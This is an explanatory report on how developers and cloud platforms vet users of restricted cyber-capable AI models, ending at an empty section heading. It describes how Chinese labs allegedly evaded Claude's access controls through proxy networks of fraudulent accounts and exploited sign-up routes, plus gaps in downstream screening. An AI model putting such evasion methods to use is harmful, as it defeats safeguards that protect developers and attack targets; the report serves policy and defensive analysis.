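# Screening the end users of restricted AI models sold through cloud platforms

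## Who stands between a model's developer and its user

The developer of an AI model, the company that trains it and sets the conditions of its use, can sell access to anyone who opens an account and accepts the terms, or only to customers it has approved beforehand. In 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and its competitor OpenAI both limited some of their models to approved customers, mostly because of what those models can do in computer security. A model that finds software flaws for people who repair them will also find them for people who want to break in. The developer therefore has reason to ask who the customer is.

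A restricted model, which only approved customers can use, can share an underlying model with one on general sale. In December 2026, Observer reported that this was the case for Claude Mythos 5.2, which customers get through Anthropic's verification programs, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Amazon had added to its cloud on November 9. The two differ in capabilities and access terms.

A developer can easily question customers who come to it directly. Many customers instead go through an intermediary, which may be a cloud service, a reseller, or a firm that has built a product on the model. The end user, the person or program that sends the request, may then have no contract with the developer. The screening gap is the difference between the users the developer has checked and the users who can access the model.

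### Three routes to a model

With a direct account, the customer accepts the developer's contract. Anthropic requires the customer and its users to follow a usage policy, which lists what people may not do with Claude. Prompts, the requests sent by people or programs, go to Anthropic's own service, and Anthropic decides how much to ask about the customer. It asks a lot about customers who want access with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the rules of its scheme for security professionals, tells individuals to have ready a government photo ID and a phone for a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw this access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

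The second route runs through a platform, a cloud service that hosts models from one or more developers and sells access under its own customer accounts. The main ones for Claude are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Agent Platform. The customer has an agreement with the cloud company and usually a further set of terms for the model. The seller can vary from model to model on the same platform. According to *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, the developer AI21 Labs sells its own models on Bedrock and the user accepts its licence, while AWS sells the Qwen models that Alibaba trains. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describes Bedrock as a service that AWS hosts and manages, and requires the customer to follow the platform's policies also.

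A customer who uses a model through a cloud platform has an account with the platform, and the developer of an ordinary model need not know that the customer exists. The prompts also stay with the platform. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS itself stores and processes any inputs and outputs it retains, and does not share them with the model's developer. How long AWS keeps them depends on the model. If AWS suspects a violation, it may ask the customer about their use of Bedrock. It may suspend access to one model or to the whole service if the customer breaks the terms or does not reply.

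Cloud platforms have carried restricted models from early on. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) listed Claude Mythos Preview on Bedrock as a "gated research preview" under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for a limited set of partner organisations. The developer of such a model adds its own check to any the platform makes. An applicant to Anthropic's program who uses a cloud account must first prove control of it, which makes it a linked account. Anthropic then verifies the organisation and attaches its approval to that account. Anthropic can withdraw the approval, while AWS decides whether to suspend the cloud account itself.

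Product names don't reliably show which route a customer is on. Anthropic also sells Claude Platform on AWS, which uses Amazon's login and billing. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* distinguishes this product from Bedrock, "where AWS is the data processor". Two customers could therefore both log in and pay through Amazon while different companies handled their prompts.

The third route is a product that another firm has built on the model. The customer signs with the product's maker, who decides what to ask about the customer's identity. Prompts pass through the maker's software before reaching whoever hosts the model. The maker can cut off a single customer, but if a company further up the chain cuts off the maker, all of the maker's customers lose the model. The end user may have little idea who these companies are. Grafana Labs, which sells software for monitoring computer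 systems, runs its chat assistant on Claude models provided by Anthropic, Google or Amazon, depending on the customer's region. The customer cannot choose the provider.

### What each company in one chain knows

ClickHouse sells a cloud database service, ClickHouse Cloud, and some of its features run on AI models. Customers can have a model write or improve a database query, or ask questions in plain English through a chat tool called ClickHouse Assistant. In April 2026, ClickHouse's *Applicable model developer terms* listed six Claude models, all on Bedrock, each alongside Anthropic's usage policy. None was a Mythos model, and nobody in this chain needed Anthropic's approval, but a restricted model inside such a product would reach people through the same series of contracts.

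Suppose an analyst at a retail company asks the Assistant which shops sold least last month. ClickHouse knows the most about her. It has a contract with her employer and a billing contact there, and someone at the retailer with the right permission controls whether the feature is on. The Assistant uses her question and the content of the retailer's database. ClickHouse's *AI compliance* says the AI features retain no customer data by default, but the addendum that ClickHouse (2026) attaches to its general terms says the company may use inputs, outputs and logs from those features to support and improve its products, though not to train models. Customers can opt out of the use for improvement. How much ClickHouse could later reconstruct about one analyst's question seems to depend on a setting in the retailer's account.

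ClickHouse can suspend the retailer for breaking the usage restrictions or creating a material security risk. The addendum also mentions money that a "Customer or Reseller" may owe, so in some cases a reseller has sold the subscription and stands between ClickHouse and the retailer.

ClickHouse is AWS's customer in this chain. The analyst's question reaches Bedrock under ClickHouse's account, and AWS holds the account's owner responsible for what its end users put in. If automated detection finds a possible violation, AWS emails ClickHouse at the address on the account. As far as the published terms show, AWS can tell that the request came from ClickHouse but not which of ClickHouse's customers sent it, unless the text of the prompt reveals this. AWS may not have that text for long, since it announces routine storage of prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and storage of flagged traffic for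 most OpenAI models, but announces neither for the six Claude models on ClickHouse's April list.

Anthropic knows the least about who is using its model, because only ClickHouse and the retailer have that information. The model runs in Amazon's service, AWS does not pass on the prompts it retains, and neither the retailer nor the analyst needs to have signed anything with Anthropic. Anthropic's usage policy reaches them as a link. ClickHouse provides the links for its customers' convenience and leaves the customers responsible for complying.

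Other makers of data software do much the same. Microsoft's *Applicable model developer licenses and terms*, which covers the Databricks service, puts the duty on the customer in nearly the same words as ClickHouse does. Snowflake passes down the usage policy and a rule that customers may use Claude only in supported countries. Where Anthropic cannot see the customer, only Snowflake or the customer can check whether that rule is being followed.

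By November 2026, ClickHouse's *Applicable model developer terms* included an exception for customers with their own Claude organisation, which is an account at Anthropic. They could link that account to ClickHouse for billing, and while it was linked, their Claude requests would go to Anthropic instead of Bedrock. The analyst would presumably notice little difference, but Anthropic would now receive her question and have her employer as a customer.

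### How many customers the platforms have

The platforms give customer numbers mostly on calls with investors. Microsoft (2026) reported 100,000 Foundry customers on July 29, 2026. Three months later, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the number at over 120,000 (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

The latest customer count for Bedrock is older. CX Today's *AWS Delivers Its Fastest Growth in 15 Quarters, CEO Announces* gives over 125,000 customers, and nearly 80% of the Fortune 100, from Amazon's results for the first quarter of 2026. Most of them appear to have been using Claude, since Anthropic (2026) said on April 20 that over 100,000 customers ran its models on Bedrock, and Amazon gives the same figure for organisations "of all sizes". On its third-quarter call, Amazon said that the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) had grown almost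 17-fold in a year (IBTimes UK, *Amazon Earnings Miss Wall Street Targets*, 2026). Existing customers could account for much of that growth, but 125,000 is probably too low by now.

A comparable count for Google's Agent Platform is harder to find. The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $30.7 billion for Google's cloud division, but that figure covers everything the division sells, so it cannot be used to work out how many customers buy AI models.

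A larger figure, "hundreds of thousands", also circulates. In Amazon's *Latest news about AWS*, it refers to enterprise customers on AWS whom Amazon supplies with AI models and infrastructure together, and it does not show how many of them use a model. Adding the Bedrock and Foundry counts gives about 245,000, but the two counts are half a year apart, and the sum counts a company with accounts on both platforms twice. The companies' statements support a figure of somewhat over a hundred thousand for either platform alone.

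These are counts of organisations, and one organisation can have a very large number of end users. NHS England, for example, which Microsoft names as a customer for its Copilot assistant, is rolling it out to 505,000 clinicians and staff. The NHS staff do not belong in the Foundry total, because Copilot is a product built on models rather than a Foundry account.

### The parts of the screening gap

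A developer that wants to know who uses its model has three things to find out. The first is which organisation holds the account, including whether it exists, who owns it and what it wants the model for. The second is which people and programs inside the organisation can use the account. A company may pass every check and still give access to a contractor whom nobody has vetted, and its programs may use API keys, which are strings of characters that work for whoever has them. The third is who the organisation's own customers are. These downstream customers may have no contract with the developer, which may never learn their names.

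In the database example, if Anthropic had examined and approved ClickHouse, it would have vetted the account holder. ClickHouse's own engineers and software would be the people and programs inside it, and the retailer and its analyst would be downstream customers. Once the retailer links its own Claude organisation, however, the retailer becomes the account holder and the analyst becomes one of the people inside it, even though her work has not changed. Which group a person belongs to depends on whose account carries the request.

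Under its verification program, Anthropic verifies the organisation, limits the number of approved users in the program's two higher levels, and requires further approval before the organisation serves customers with the model.

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice from banking, the seller verifies a customer's identity, ownership and purpose before providing service. The check by itself covers only the account holder. An allow-list then enforces the result by restricting the model to approved accounts. Anyone who can get into an approved account can therefore use the model, including people the developer would have turned away.

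A safety classifier is an automated filter that checks requests and answers and blocks or flags the dangerous ones. It does not need to know who sent a request, so it is the only measure here that works on downstream customers the developer knows nothing about. But a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems and report the weak points, may send the same request as a real attacker. Anthropic therefore invites security staff to apply for its program if Claude blocks their authorised tests.

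Approved applicants get an access tier that sets what kinds of requests the model will answer for them. The filter blocks less at higher tiers, so a mistake about who is using the account can do more damage.

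## How customers were checked before restricted models, 2018 to early 2026

Researchers proposed most of these measures years before 2026, usually to address other problems. Some wanted an alternative to publishing dangerous AI systems for anyone to copy. Others wanted governments to know who was renting enough computing power to build such a system. The checks that companies introduced were mostly simpler, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported that people had evaded its checks on a large scale.

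### Access to a model without a copy of it

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, where specialists in AI and security discussed how people might use AI to do harm. At the time, machine-learning researchers published much of their work openly, often with the source code, and anyone who downloaded it could use it as they liked. Brundage and colleagues suggested "central access licensing" as an alternative. Customers would use a capability such as image recognition on the provider's computers without receiving its code. The provider could limit how fast each customer used the service, which would make abuses such as mass fraudulent email less profitable. It could also ban malicious use in its terms and take legal action against customers who broke them.

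These safeguards applied to whatever an account did, and none required the provider to find out who the customer was. They were meant to let everyone use the capability while keeping the technology behind it from people who would misuse it. One question Brundage and colleagues left open was how well a provider could tell malicious use from legitimate use.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also proposed an arrangement closer to the restricted models of 2026. Developers would share especially hazardous capabilities, such as those that lend themselves to automated hacking, only with organisations or individuals that met certain criteria. Recipients might need established security routines, or might have to accept random inspections by other members of the group or by an outside agency. If the group's analysis found no harm in wider release, the developer would then publish.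 One of the paper's 26 authors was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive. The proposal was only a sketch, with a list of questions for further research, and it did not address what a trusted organisation's own customers might do with the capability.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) developed the idea of central access further. The developer keeps the model on a server and decides who may use it, for what, and how much. The developer must also stop users from copying or altering the model, since the other rules would not apply to a copy. Shevlane distinguished controls built into the software from controls in the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from its training data, or could leave the model unchanged, vet users, and turn away anyone who wants it for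 diagnosis. Laboratories that make DNA to order already screened orders this way.

The procedural approach lets a developer give different customers different levels of access and change those levels later, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model. OpenAI approved users, and outside developers needed further approval for applications they built on the model. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. Its motives were partly commercial, but it also feared that people would use an openly published model to mass-produce disinformation. Google likewise limited who could use its image-recognition service to identify celebrities.

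The applications brought in end users whom OpenAI had not approved, so OpenAI limited what each application could do. It would probably have accepted a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but it wanted to avoid one that would talk about anything. OpenAI received every prompt, so it could in theory notice if an application became more open-ended than its maker had promised.

This works less well for the models and routes at issue in 2026. A developer can check an application's prompts only if it receives them, and when a model runs on Bedrock, AWS does not give the developer the prompts it retains. Narrowing the application also helps less in computer security, because a tool that only finds flaws in software is still dangerous if the wrong person uses it.

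Shevlane addressed the objection that structured access gives AI companies too much power. A company with a service to sell may make poor decisions about who should have it, and may not be accountable to anyone for them. He replied that governments could set the rules, as they do for shops that sell alcohol, or independent bodies could. He also suggested a central repository for models from many developers, where experts would decide who could use each one. Bedrock and Foundry offer models from many developers, but Anthropic still decides who may use its restricted models there.

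### Identity checks on buyers of computing power

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips through a cloud service, and American providers did not have to verify who was renting them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government close this loophole with checks modelled on those in banking.

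The scheme would apply only to customers who rented a very large amount of computing power. Egan and Heim measured computing power as the total number of calculations, and suggested an initial threshold of about the amount needed to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so very few projects would reach the threshold. The cloud provider would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would finish its checks before the customer crossed it.

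The checks were thorough. A customer might have to supply proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and board members. The provider would identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, and record their nationality, home address and government ID number. It would ask what the computing power was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer was subletting it to. It would then report customers who fitted a "high-risk" profile to the government.

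The provider would use billing records, which already show how many chips a customer has used and for how long. To protect privacy, it would not look at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim accepted that this made it hard to verify a customer's stated purpose.

This scheme would not detect a customer who sends a few prompts to a hosted model. Egan and Heim expressly excluded inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. The threshold was set for projects that use thousands of chips, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of that computing power. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because a person using a hosted model does not rent chips. The platform runs the model and sells the answers, so chip rental records would identify the platform or the developer, not the person using the model.

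A very large order for computing power is a reasonable warning sign in training, because more computation generally produces a more capable model. It is a less useful sign when someone is using a finished model, because they get its full capability with the first prompt. A company that summarises millions of documents will use far more computing power than a person who asks for help with one break-in.

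Egan and Heim drew two warnings from the history of banking. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Once banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers began splitting theirs into smaller ones. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to split large projects in the same way. They wanted cloud providers to share information about suspicious customers, although competition law might limit this.

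### The American draft rule for cloud providers

Egan and Heim thought the government might already have the legal authority it needed. On January 19, 2021, President Trump had issued Executive Order 13984, which told the Department of Commerce to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud infrastructure. The order was a response to hacking and was not specific to AI. Foreign hackers were renting American servers for an attack, abandoning them and quickly renting others. Some used foreign resellers that might keep no record of who their customers were.

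The Department of Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. Several commenters doubted that the checks would work, since experienced attackers would know how to avoid them. In October 2023, a second order, Executive Order 14110 on AI, added duties concerning foreign resellers and the training of large models. On January 29, 2024, the department published a draft rule covering both orders, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*.

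Under the draft, every American provider would have to write a customer identification program suited to its size and risks. The provider would collect at least the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would use this information to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. The draft defined a beneficial owner as anyone who owned at least 25% of a company or had substantial control over it. If all of them were American, the provider would have no further duties. Otherwise, it would have to verify their identities, with documents or by other means, and keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

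The Department of Commerce left national identification numbers out of the draft because it thought verifying them would be unnecessary and too burdensome. The draft's identity check was much lighter than the one Anthropic later required of security professionals, but it would have applied to every foreign customer of an American cloud infrastructure provider, except where the department exempted providers or types of account for good security practices. The department could also have restricted or banned accounts from particular countries, or held by particular foreign persons, after finding a pattern of malicious use.

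The draft applied the same duties to foreign resellers, meaning any foreign person or company that held an account with an American provider in order to sell the service on. The American provider would have to make sure that each reseller had its own written identification program, collected the same minimum information, verified its foreign customers and kept the records. A reseller would also have to tell the provider whenever a foreign customer used the service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and the provider would forward the report to the government. If the reseller did not report, the provider would have to stop it from selling the service. American resellers counted as providers themselves, though they could adopt the identification program of the company they bought from.

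This proposal came closer than any other before 2026 to covering customers behind an intermediary, because each seller would have had to identify its own buyers. It would still have missed many users of hosted models. The draft covered services on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined", such as a rented server. People who send prompts to a hosted model do not run their own software on it, so the draft probably would not have covered a service that sold only a model's answers. A foreign company that also rented servers from the same cloud provider would have been checked anyway.

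The draft also used "customer" to mean someone with a contract for a cloud account. Downstream customers have no such contract, so the cloud provider would still not have known who they were unless the company they dealt with was in effect reselling the infrastructure itself.

The AI part of the draft had a similar limit. It required a report when a foreign person trained a worrying model, but not when they used one that somebody else had trained. Its description of worrying models included any that could help with "vulnerability discovery", much the same ability that led Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict models two years later.

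The Department of Commerce (2024) proposal seems never to have become law. A March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as not enacted, and the department appears to have neither issued a final rule nor formally withdrawn the proposal since. The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis, the October 2023 order from which the department took the duties for foreign resellers. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes that order as "now-repealed". The 2021 order could perhaps support a narrower version.

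### The first checks on people who used models

Developers and platforms meanwhile set up their own checks. Microsoft introduced an application form for Azure OpenAI, the cloud service through which it sold OpenAI's models. Microsoft asked the questions, and a customer could get the models without applying to OpenAI.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a verification process for organisations that used its models through its own API. The process required a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies, and that verification would let it keep offering more advanced capabilities to the rest.

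The 90-day limit made it harder to set up many organisations, since one person could verify only about four a year, but it did little to control who used an account afterwards. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, pointed out that OpenAI was verifying organisations and not individual users. One person's ID could therefore cover everyone using a company's account, including staff who joined later and programs that held its API keys. Litan contrasted this with Microsoft's login system, which connects to companies' existing systems for managing employee identities.

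She also thought that checking customers before giving them access could create a false sense of security, because criminals can take over a machine that has already logged in. She advised looking for abnormal behaviour in each account and monitoring all of the model's inputs and outputs, and expected the companies using the model to do much of this themselves. Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe was more positive. He compared the process to the identity checks that cryptocurrency businesses make to prevent money laundering, and saw it as a simple form of regulation that did not need a completely new system.

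For downstream customers, OpenAI relied on guidance recommending that developers know their own customers and limit what users could enter, as IT Brew noted. In February 2026, it began Trusted Access for Cyber, a separate scheme for verified cybersecurity defenders.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on selling Claude in unsupported regions, including China, to firms with majority owners in those regions, wherever the firms were located. Until then, a Chinese company could get around the ban by opening an office or subsidiary in another country.

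A customer's ownership is harder to check than its location. An address or internet connection may reveal the country, but finding the majority owner can mean following a chain of holding companies, and the owner may change after the customer signs up. Egan and Heim had described how American regulators struggled with shell companies, which people set up to hide ownership. On a cloud platform, Anthropic would also depend on another company to ask customers who owns them, at least for its ordinary models.

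### Stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts

In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit over stolen Azure OpenAI credentials, and the case became public in January 2025. The case illustrates Litan's point about logged-in machines, since a thief with a legitimate customer's credentials gets an account that has already passed its checks. To catch the thief, somebody would have to notice the account behaving differently, or the customer would have to notice requests it had not made.

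A different problem is customers who were never genuine. According to IT Brew, Bloomberg reported an early sign of this in January 2025, when it wrote that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people take a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. The researchers believed those people had links to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) gave a much fuller account. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy abilities it would otherwise have to develop itself. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange over 16 million prompts and answers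 with the model.

MiniMax accounted for most of the traffic, with over 13 million exchanges. Moonshot had over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The average across all accounts was nearly 700 exchanges, but usage was uneven. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so those must have averaged several thousand exchanges each.

The developers gained access to Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to it and other models without permission. These services spread their traffic over large networks of accounts, and when Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to detect. Anthropic had not approved those customers either, so even if it had correctly identified an account as a reseller's, it would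 not have known who was sending any particular prompt.

Anthropic wrote that the networks spread their traffic across its own API "as well as third-party cloud platforms". It did not name the platforms or say how many of the accounts and exchanges were on them, so the figures cannot be used to compare the platforms' checks with its own.

Anthropic described detection tools that work on traffic through its API. For cloud platforms, it mentioned sharing technical indicators, which are traces that might help another company recognise the same people. If a fraudulent customer used Claude only through Bedrock, AWS would probably have had to detect that customer, perhaps after Anthropic warned it what to look for.

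The most commonly exploited sign-up routes were educational accounts, security research programs and startup organisations, and Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for all three. The security research programs matter most for restricted models, because an applicant who passes as a security professional gets more than an ordinary account.

These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, and it used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips, so it had reasons to present the problem as serious. It did describe its evidence, though in general terms. It compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. The figures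 are probably a fair guide to the scale of what Anthropic found, but it is unknown how much it missed.

The copying was also easier to detect than many other kinds of misuse would be. A developer needs a great many of Claude's answers to train on them, and Anthropic looked for huge volumes of similar prompts, aimed at the same narrow ability, from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model was released during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Someone who wanted help with one attack on one company might need only one account and a few dozen prompts, and most of the signs that exposed MiniMax would be missing.

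## OpenAI's verified defenders, February to autumn 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it considered its most capable so far in computer security. OpenAI's safeguards against attackers also hindered professional defenders, so the program offered them fewer refusals if they first proved who they were. Less than three weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that fraudsters had been getting Claude accounts through security research programs.

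OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". An attacker could send the same request about someone else's system, so OpenAI decided to look at the user as well as the request.

### From the first levels to Daybreak

At launch, ordinary users got GPT-5.3-Codex with standard safeguards. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and safety classifiers checked for suspicious activity. Individuals who passed an identity check faced fewer of these restrictions. Researchers and teams who needed an even more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only program.

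The identity check for individuals was automated. Users sent a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with machine-written articles, reported that from the start companies could instead request access for a whole security team. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* described the same arrangement in April. By August, OpenAI was telling enterprise customers that a check on the organisation might replace individual ID checks.

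On April 14, OpenAI added more levels for members willing to give further evidence that they worked in cyber defence. Members at the highest levels could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. It could also help with binary reverse engineering, or analysing a program without its source code, for example to check for malware. OpenAI first offered the model to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Existing members had to request it separately.

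OpenAI first gave membership figures when it announced these levels in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It said it was expanding the program to "thousands" of verified individuals and "hundreds" of teams, which is more a plan than a count. In November, it again spoke of "thousands" of security professionals, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI does not seem to have published an exact number or a breakdown by level, so it is unclear how many of these people could use the most permissive models.

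Dataconomy (2026) reported on April 30 that OpenAI was aiming for a larger group than Anthropic, which had limited Mythos to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing. *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* (Cole, 2026) lists Deutsche Telekom, the bank BBVA and the security company Sophos among the European members of OpenAI's programme.

On May 7, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares levels of access using requests about a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards would not write code to exploit the flaw and instead offered defensive help, such as a version scanner. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

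The next request was to run the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and tested it on a local server. The published request included no evidence that the user had permission to attack the website. At this level of access, OpenAI relied more on what it already knew about the user, along with monitoring and limits on approved uses.

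In August, OpenAI divided the scheme, by then part of its Daybreak security program, into two access tiers. Daybreak Blue gave approved members general-purpose models with fewer safeguards. Daybreak Red added models OpenAI trained specifically for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The tiers differ greatly on the most dangerous requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports OpenAI's own test of requests for such things as exploit chains, which combine several flaws, and ways around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model but not the model's own refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

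An attacker mistakenly approved for Blue would therefore get little extra help with requests of this kind, while one approved for Red would avoid most of the refusals. In August, OpenAI said both tiers were open to approved individuals and organisations. By November it accepted Red applications only from organisations, although a few individuals had access as exceptions.

### What an enterprise applicant signs

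The enterprise application has sections on the organisation, its main contact, its relationship with OpenAI and its planned use of the program. In a version from late November, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI also asks whether the applicant is a government body or working on behalf of one.

The person who submits the form must confirm that the answers are accurate and complete, to the best of their knowledge after reasonable enquiries. They also confirm that they have authority to sign for the company and have the necessary internal approvals. If any answer stops being true, they must tell OpenAI promptly in writing. After submitting the form, they show a government ID and give basic information about the business.

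In August, OpenAI attached an addendum to the form that made these answers part of its contract with the customer. A false answer, or failure to report a change, is a material breach. The customer may use the program only for defensive and authorised security work, such as analysing malware and testing systems with permission, and may not use it to break into systems, steal data or help sanctioned organisations.

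The customer may give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need. It may not share its credentials with third parties, or sell or share the model's capabilities, without OpenAI's express prior written consent. A security consultancy can therefore use the model to test a client's systems with the client's permission, but it cannot let the client use the model.

OpenAI repeated in November that members must not use Daybreak in products for customers or other external users. Companies that want to offer such products can apply to a separate partner program, where OpenAI reviews the proposed use and helps build the product and its safeguards. The addendum has stricter terms for government access, which prohibit resale and any use by downstream customers. Contractors may use government access only for the approved government work.

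After approval, OpenAI may ask for more documents or assurances, impose new conditions, or suspend or end access without a refund whenever it decides this is necessary. The addendum does not commit OpenAI to checking members at fixed intervals, so a company could presumably go a long time without being asked for anything if nothing looked wrong.

The customer is responsible for everything people do with its approved credentials, and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised use. If someone breaks the addendum's terms and a third party is harmed, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities and legal costs, unless the customer is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. This gives companies a strong financial reason to choose their users carefully, though OpenAI does not prescribe how to vet them.

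### Who checks a Bedrock customer's staff

In April, OpenAI warned that customers using third-party platforms might face limits on the permissive models, because OpenAI might have less direct visibility of the user, their systems and the purpose of the request. It gave a similar warning about zero data retention (ZDR), under which nobody stores prompts and answers after the service has handled a request. GPT-5.5-Cyber never became generally available through cloud platforms, but GPT-5.6-Cyber reached Amazon Bedrock on August 11, the day after its release.

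A Bedrock customer must first enrol in OpenAI's program, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). Once OpenAI has approved the customer, AWS requires a second request through the team that manages the customer's cloud account. The governing contract is the "OpenAI Services Agreement - Amazon Bedrock", which AWS publishes on its page of terms for other companies' models. The addendum becomes part of that agreement.

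OpenAI knows which company has applied to use a Daybreak model on Bedrock and what that company plans to do. It can also demand more information from the company later, even though AWS runs the model. In the ClickHouse example, by contrast, the retailer could use Claude without a contract with Anthropic.

Suppose a bank applies. Its head of security completes the form and shows OpenAI an ID. OpenAI approves the bank, AWS makes the model available in the bank's cloud account, and the bank's administrator gives ten analysts permission to use it. The published procedure does not require OpenAI or AWS to check those analysts' IDs. The bank has to decide whether they are suitable, and it is responsible to OpenAI if one of them misuses the model.

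OpenAI can control individual users more closely on its own services than on Bedrock. The addendum defines approved credentials as an organisation's ID, its API keys and the specific user IDs that OpenAI has approved. For GPT-5.5-Cyber in Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI required approval of the specific user account. The definition fits Bedrock less well because an organisation's staff can log in there with AWS credentials.

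OpenAI would also be less likely to notice a dishonest analyst on Bedrock. Amazon (2026) says customers do not have to share data with OpenAI to use either Daybreak model. A repost of AWS's announcement by HKU SPACE AI Hub says AWS keeps traffic flagged by its classifiers for up to 30 days, unless the customer obtains ZDR. The bank or AWS would therefore probably have to notice the misuse first. OpenAI has checked the bank and the person who applied, but it relies on the bank to check the other users.

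### Hardware keys and stolen accounts

OpenAI planned to require every individual member to log in with a hardware-backed passkey starting September 1, 2026. A passkey replaces a password with a secret stored on a device. The device uses the secret to answer a challenge from the genuine website but never sends the secret, so a fake login page cannot collect it. OpenAI requires at least one passkey on a physical security key. A passkey stored in software or copied between devices does not qualify.

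OpenAI had introduced the rule in stages. In May, it told individuals who used its most permissive models to turn on stronger account security by June 1. The September rule covered all individual members, and those who did not comply would return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The deadline for existing members on OpenAI's November help page was October 1, so OpenAI seems to have given them another month.

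An individual applying in November needed a paid ChatGPT plan and had to be at least 18. The applicant first registered two secure ways to log in, at least one of them a physical key, and saved a set of recovery keys. They then went through the identity check. OpenAI could still reject an applicant who had completed these steps.

The stronger security setting disables passwords, login codes sent by text or email, and ordinary account recovery by email, so a thief can no longer use them to reach the restricted tier. But a member who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account for good.

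None of this stops a dishonest member. Someone who applied in order to attack other people's systems has the key and can log in normally. They could also send requests on behalf of somebody OpenAI had rejected. The key also does little against the problem Litan described in 2025, in which a criminal takes over a computer whose owner has already logged in.

The rule does not cover organisations either. In May, OpenAI let them attest instead that their own login system was resistant to phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up their login details. Such a system protects people's logins but does not by itself protect API keys. For GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, OpenAI added a list of approved internet addresses for API requests, so a thief with a stolen API key would also have to send requests from one of those addresses.

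### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

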